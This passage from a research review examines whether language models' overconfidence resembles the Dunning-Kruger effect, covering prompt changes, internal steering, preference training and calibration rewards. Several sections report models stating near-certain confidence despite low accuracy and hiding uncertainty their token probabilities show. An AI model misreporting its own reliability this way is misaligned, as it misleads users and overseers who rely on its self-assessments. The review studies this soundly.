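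Moore has two newer comparisons of people and models under way. In *Overconfidence in people and LLMs*, Moore (2026) asks both to assign probabilities to the possible answers, and counts them as overprecise if that distribution is narrower than the true one. The second study, *Overconfidence in people and Large Language Models*, is listed on the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects predictions of results before researchers release them. It measures all three forms of overconfidence on one task. People and models guess how others answered a survey, as in the game show *Family Feud*, and then estimate their own performance and other people's. The platform took forecasts until 30 November 2026 and has not posted the outcome.

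## Changing the prompt, the training or the model's internals: what causes the high confidence?

Models that differ in skill also differ in size, age and training, so none of the comparisons so far can show that low skill causes poor self-assessment. An experiment that changes only one thing can show this. Kruger and Dunning ran one when they taught some of their students the logic of the card puzzles. With language models, researchers can change the question, the training or the activity inside the network, and check whether skill and confidence change together.

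### Changing the question

Xu and colleagues, in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, gave three models physics, chemistry and biology questions at school, college and expert level, in batches of ten. In one condition, the model answered a batch and estimated how many it had got right. In another, it only estimated how many it could answer, and a separate prompt collected the answers. Each model's average accuracy differed by no more than a percentage point between these conditions. The table gives average ECE in percentage points.

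| Model | Expert questions, after answering | Expert questions, without answering | School and college biology, after answering | School and college biology, without answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.1 | 15.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 50.2 | 16.1 | 9.5 | 14.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 38.6 | 16.8 | 7.0 | 13.7 |

Leaving out the answers greatly reduced the error on expert questions. But Claude and Llama became worse calibrated on the easier biology questions. They got about 90% of those right, so they had little room to overestimate, and the new errors must be mostly underestimates. Their estimates had dropped on easy and hard questions alike. Only GPT-4o became clearly more sensitive to difficulty. (The paper credits GPT-4o with a 58% fall in average ECE compared with ordinary prompting, but its table has swapped the averages for GPT-4o and Claude. The subject-by-subject figures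 give 43% for GPT-4o and 58% for Claude.)

Xu and colleagues also tested smaller and larger Llama models. On expert physics, Llama-3-8B's estimated accuracy was 81% when it answered the questions first and 53% when it didn't, while its actual accuracy was about 34% both times. Llama-3.2-90B's estimate fell only from 81% to 74%, and its actual accuracy was about 42%. Without answers, the overestimate was 19 points for the weaker model and 32 for the stronger one. Changing the prompt was thus enough to reverse the usual pattern, in which weaker models overestimate more, though one subject can't establish a trend.

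Changing the prompt sometimes turns overconfidence into underconfidence. On 100 obscure factual questions, GPT-4o stated 87% confidence with an ordinary prompt and got 31% right. When asked to estimate its confidence without giving an answer, it stated 25%, while its accuracy was 36%. Leaving out the answer doesn't reliably prevent overestimation either. The agents in the previous section gave their forecasts before starting work, and those forecasts were still far too high.

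Models predicted high scores when told to play an "expert" and low scores when told to play a "layman", but answered about equally well in both roles. This is limited evidence about self-assessment, because the prompt asked how many questions a person of that kind could answer. A layman probably would do worse, but playing one doesn't remove the model's knowledge. The demographic personas are better evidence, because their prompt asked how many questions "you" could answer. Claude and Llama gave lower estimates when playing women than when playing men, with little change in accuracy, while GPT-4o's estimates barely changed. The results for race are unclear, because the paper describes the Asian persona as more confident than other races in its introduction but as underconfident in its conclusion.

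Even the choice of rating scale matters. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, had six models rate their confidence in their answers to knowledge, mathematics and misconception questions. On the usual 0–100 scale, each model's three most common ratings made up between 78% and 92% of its total. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of exactly 100 to 68% of its answers, and 79% of those were correct. When the scale ran from 3 to 38, Qwen3-30B gave ratings well outside that range in 21% of its replies, and most ratings from every model were still multiples of five.

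A confidence scale from 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones best in all six models, while accuracy hardly changed. Meta-$d'$ rose by 0.03 to 0.12 compared with the usual scale, which is small next to the spread between models, from 1.22 to 1.84. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 made separation much worse, though part of that may be because Dai and Wang counted a rating as high if it lay in the top tenth or twentieth of the scale. A model that keeps stating 95 is in the top tenth of a 0–100 scale but not of a 60–100 scale.

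They also report that the less accurate models made poorer use of their information, as measured by meta-$d'$ divided by $d'$. This ratio has a correlation of 0.82 with accuracy across the six models, but that isn't direct support for the dual burden, because dividing by $d'$ removed none of the effect of skill. They calculated $d'$ from the confidence ratings too, and it came out between 1.9 and 2.0 for every model, although accuracy ranged from 68% to 81%. The correlation therefore reflects the familiar finding that weaker models separate their right and wrong answers less well.

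### Doubt that doesn't reach the stated number

If weak models lack the information to doubt their answers, no measure of confidence should show much doubt. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) compared five small models' stated confidence with their token probabilities on the same questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE of token probability | ECE of stated confidence |
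|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 15.7 | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.7 | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.9 | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.5 | 0.125 | 0.707 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29.4 | 0.192 | 0.608 |

Stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above token probability. Llama-3.2-3B's token probabilities were close to calibrated, but its stated confidence was far too high. On easier tests, the two measures had similar errors, and stated confidence was sometimes better.

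Faulty grading could explain some of the gap between confidence and accuracy. The scoring program read only the first character of each reply, and on another test Karmakar and Chatterjee found that this rule marked most correct answers wrong when models explained their reasoning first. But grading can't affect the difference between stated confidence and token probabilities, because neither depends on the answer key. Kim and Kang showed that token probabilities also vary with the preceding text, so they don't measure only the model's knowledge. Still, a model that spreads its probability over several options and then states 90% has uncertainty that it fails to report.

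A model's stated confidence is only weakly related to its token probabilities from one question to the next. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.135 between them across 30 models and eight classification tasks. Adding approving or critical remarks to the prompt raised stated confidence without bringing it closer to the token probabilities.

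### The parts of the network that write the number

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of stated confidence inside two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The models answered a factual question and then rated their confidence in the answer from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, the researchers reran the rating step with the correct answer in its place, and measured how strongly the network favoured high numbers (70 to 99) over low ones (0 to 30) just before it wrote the rating.

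They then took the wrong answers where this swap sharply lowered the preference for high numbers, and estimated how much each connection between parts of the network contributed to the drop. Fewer than 0.6% of the connections accounted for most of the effect, and removing them eliminated 74–79% of the preference for high numbers. The most important parts were in the middle and later layers. In Qwen, these were mainly MLP blocks, which transform the information at each position in the text. In Llama, they also included two attention heads, which carry information from one position to another. The important parts were largely the same for all three sets of questions.

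To test whether these parts cause the high ratings, Zhao and colleagues altered the top ten while the model was producing its rating. One method replaced each part's output with a fixed average. The other, called steering, subtracted a fraction $\alpha$ of an "overconfidence direction":

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha\,v$$

Here $h$ is the part's output, and $v$ is the average difference between its output for the model's original wrong answer and its output after the swap. The answer was already fixed before steering, so accuracy could not change. The table shows results at the steering strength that gave the lowest ECE. The last column gives the Brier score of a model that states its own overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

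| Model and questions | ECE before and after | Brier score before and after | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, PopQA (facts of varying fame) | 0.492, 0.111 | 0.430, 0.130 | 0.14 |
| Qwen, Natural Questions | 0.551, 0.103 | 0.485, 0.159 | 0.16 |
| Llama, Natural Questions | 0.507, 0.088 | 0.453, 0.199 | 0.16 |
| Qwen, MMLU | 0.281, 0.188 | 0.310, 0.263 | 0.23 |

Steering removed most of the error on the factual questions and about a third of it on MMLU. The steered ratings never did much better than a constant rating, and in two cases they did worse. So the intervention mostly lowered average confidence and gave users little help in spotting wrong answers. Platt scaling, which adjusts the ratings afterwards without changing the network, achieved a lower ECE in all four cases where the team compared the two methods.

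In a control experiment, the team replaced Qwen's wrong answers with the truth, with a plausible wrong answer, or with an unrelated phrase of similar length, such as "board game" for a question about a man's occupation. The preference for high numbers fell by 8.5, 7.7 and 8.7 units respectively. These parts of the network therefore seem to respond to whether the answer is the one the model gave, and hardly at all to whether it is true. This fits the finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that models state more confidence in an answer when it is their own.

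The result is limited because the team selected cases where inserting the truth lowered confidence. In other cases it raised confidence, and an analysis of those cases found none of the same top ten parts. The models may therefore also have some parts that respond to truth. The experiment used only two models of similar size, so it can't show whether weaker models have more of this bias.

### Training on human preferences

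Developers usually train a language model first on a huge body of text, then on examples of good replies, and finally on human preferences. In the last stage, a second model, the reward model, often learns to predict which replies people prefer, and the language model learns to produce replies that score well. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) compared models before and after this stage. Their confidence ratings on common-sense questions were spread over the scale before it and mostly at the top afterwards.

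*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) offers a likely reason for the high confidence. It found that a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with emphatic certainty 0.82, and statements with a hedge −1.86. Human raters did not favor emphatic certainty either, but they did mark down hedging. A model trained on such scores learns to leave out its doubts, even well-founded ones.

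Zhang and colleagues compared untuned models with versions tuned to follow instructions, a broader change that often includes preference training. The average ECE of stated confidence was 0.191 for the untuned models and 0.287 for the tuned ones. The tuned models' stated confidence was, if anything, slightly more closely related to their token probabilities, so the extra error doesn't look like a loss of information. But the untuned models were also prompted differently, with two worked examples that included confidence ratings, which may have affected the numbers they gave.

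The evidence is not entirely consistent. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review, cites Tian and colleagues as finding that models' stated confidence numbers became better calibrated after preference training, while their token probabilities became less well calibrated. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found that one Llama model's token probabilities became more concentrated at each successive stage of training. Preference training probably raises stated confidence in many models, but its effect on calibration depends on their initial calibration and how researchers asked for their confidence.

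### Training the skill

The dual-burden account makes a causal prediction: a model that gets better at a task should also get better at telling when it is wrong. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, came close to testing this, though they were after something else. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and rewarded it only for right answers. In a second version, the reward also depended on the stated confidence $q$:

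$$R = y - (q-y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model maximises this reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right. The team tested all versions on HotpotQA and on six other sets of questions that they had not trained on.

| Version | HotpotQA accuracy (%) | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy on other tests (%) | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
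| Before training | 39.7 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Rewarded for right answers | 63.0 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Rewarded for right answers and calibrated confidence | 62.1 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

Rewarding right answers raised accuracy on HotpotQA by 23 points, but the model's stated confidence became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The trained model's ECE and Brier score both equal its error rate, which means it stated close to 100% confidence almost every time, up from an average of about 93% before training. ECE and overestimation fell only because accuracy rose more than confidence did, so the drop does not show a gain in self-knowledge. Plotted as two participants, the model before and after training would form a Dunning-Kruger pattern.

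The other tests serve as a control, because accuracy there hardly changed. Confidence rose by about seven points on them, as it did on HotpotQA, so the rise did not depend on improved skill at the task. AUROC also fell by 0.04 on both HotpotQA and the other tests, so the large gain in skill on HotpotQA brought no advantage in stated self-assessment.

This may not refute the dual burden, because after training the model always stated 100% confidence, which couldn't reflect any insight it may have gained. On HotpotQA, the skilled version's average token probability for its answer had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.50 for its stated confidence, so the token probabilities contained some information about its errors that the stated confidence didn't. Without the same measurement from before training, we can't tell whether skill had added to that information.

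Similar training gives similar results in a newer model, Qwen3-8B. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) rewarded it for correct answers and found that its average confidence rose from about 88% to above 98%. Accuracy improved, but a measure of overconfidence worsened from 0.312 to 0.362. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), the same kind of training raised accuracy on mathematics from 59% to 64% and AUROC from 0.72 to 0.73. The dual burden predicts a gain in AUROC, but this one is tiny. The fine-tuning in *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* can't add to this evidence, because the paper's correlations leave out accuracy.

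### Training self-assessment while skill stays the same

The reverse experiment has a clearer result. If low skill kept a model from judging its answers, training on confidence alone should achieve little. But in the last row of the table above, AUROC on HotpotQA rose from 0.50 to 0.69 and ECE fell to 0.03, while accuracy was about the same as in the row before it. Instructions to reason about uncertainty were not the main reason, because when Damani and colleagues gave those instructions to the version rewarded only for right answers, its ECE fell only slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34.

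Wang and colleagues adjusted confidence without rewarding right answers. They had Qwen3-8B attempt each training question 50 times, then trained it to state a confidence for each attempt equal to the average of its success rate on that question and the attempt's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Its accuracy on mathematics stayed close to 59%, while AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.80. It was less skilled than the version trained on right answers, but considerably better at recognising its mistakes.

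The improvement carried over only partly to general-knowledge and reasoning tests outside mathematics. ECE improved from 0.47 to 0.25, but AUROC worsened from 0.66 to 0.61. The model had learned to state lower confidence everywhere, but to tell its right answers from its wrong ones only on the kind of problem it had practised. A defender of the dual burden could reasonably say that graded practice in mathematics teaches something about mathematics, even if accuracy doesn't rise.

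Other models' self-assessment can also change with little change in skill. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) trained GPT-4.1-mini to state its confidence better. On new questions from the same subject, both calibration and discrimination generally improved, while accuracy changed very little. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) reports a larger effect, with the correlation between confidence and accuracy rising from 0.04 to 0.73. But that study compared stated confidence before training with a readout from inside the network afterwards, so an unknown part of the rise comes from the change in measurement. Training can also lower confidence too much. After *Direct Confidence Alignment* (2025) trained models to state numbers closer to their internal confidence, Mistral-7B stated 40–50% for most questions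 and was underconfident on every test.

High numbers are hard to unlearn by trial and error, and Wang and colleagues explain why. Before training on confidence, three models from different developers stated less than 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers, including their wrong answers. Let $\pi_i$ be how often a model states number $i$, $u_i$ the average reward for stating it, and $J$ the average reward over all the numbers it states. The push that training gives to number $i$ is

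$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

If a model almost never states 20%, $\pi_i$ is almost zero, and training barely reinforces that number even when it would be correct. This helps explain why a model can keep stating its usual confidence levels despite a reward designed to correct them. After training with the reward that Damani's team used, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) likewise found that, even after training for calibration, stated confidence on programming problems stayed clustered at the same few values for right and wrong answers.

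### Habit or blindness?

A tendency to state high numbers explains most of the overestimation in these experiments. Changing the prompt or making a small change inside the network moved confidence by tens of points without changing accuracy. When training raised accuracy on one task, confidence rose just as much on tasks where accuracy had not changed. This tendency is enough to make the weakest models appear the most overconfident, as it did with Shen's small models.

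Blindness specific to low skill can't explain these results, but it may exist alongside the habit. Weaker models were worse at recognising their mistakes on competition mathematics, and the small agents were worse than GLM-5.2 at judging finished work. These are differences in discrimination, and a model can discriminate poorly without overestimating itself. The dual burden could explain overestimation only if weak models were also unable to learn how often they are wrong. The training experiments suggest they can learn this, at least when someone grades their answers.

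No published experiment cleanly separates the two explanations, but one based on Kruger and Dunning's card-puzzle lesson could. Their students took the lesson after answering the puzzles, so it could change how they judged their answers but not the answers themselves.

For models, researchers would start with one that is weak in two subjects, such as organic chemistry and contract law, and save its answers to a few thousand questions in each. They would then train one copy on chemistry texts and another on law texts. The training should include no rewards for right answers and no examples of stated confidence, since either can change how sure a model sounds. Both copies would rate the same saved answers without being told who wrote them. Researchers would use a separate set of questions to confirm that each copy had improved in its own subject.

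Accuracy on the saved answers is fixed, so subtracting it from confidence can't produce a difference between the copies. If the dual-burden account is right, the chemistry copy should state lower confidence than the law copy in the wrong chemistry answers, but not in the right ones, and the law copy should show the same pattern on law answers. If the cause is a general habit of stating high confidence, both copies should still do so for right and wrong answers. The experiment would need to be repeated with models from several developers, because two copies of one model can't show whether the result holds for others.
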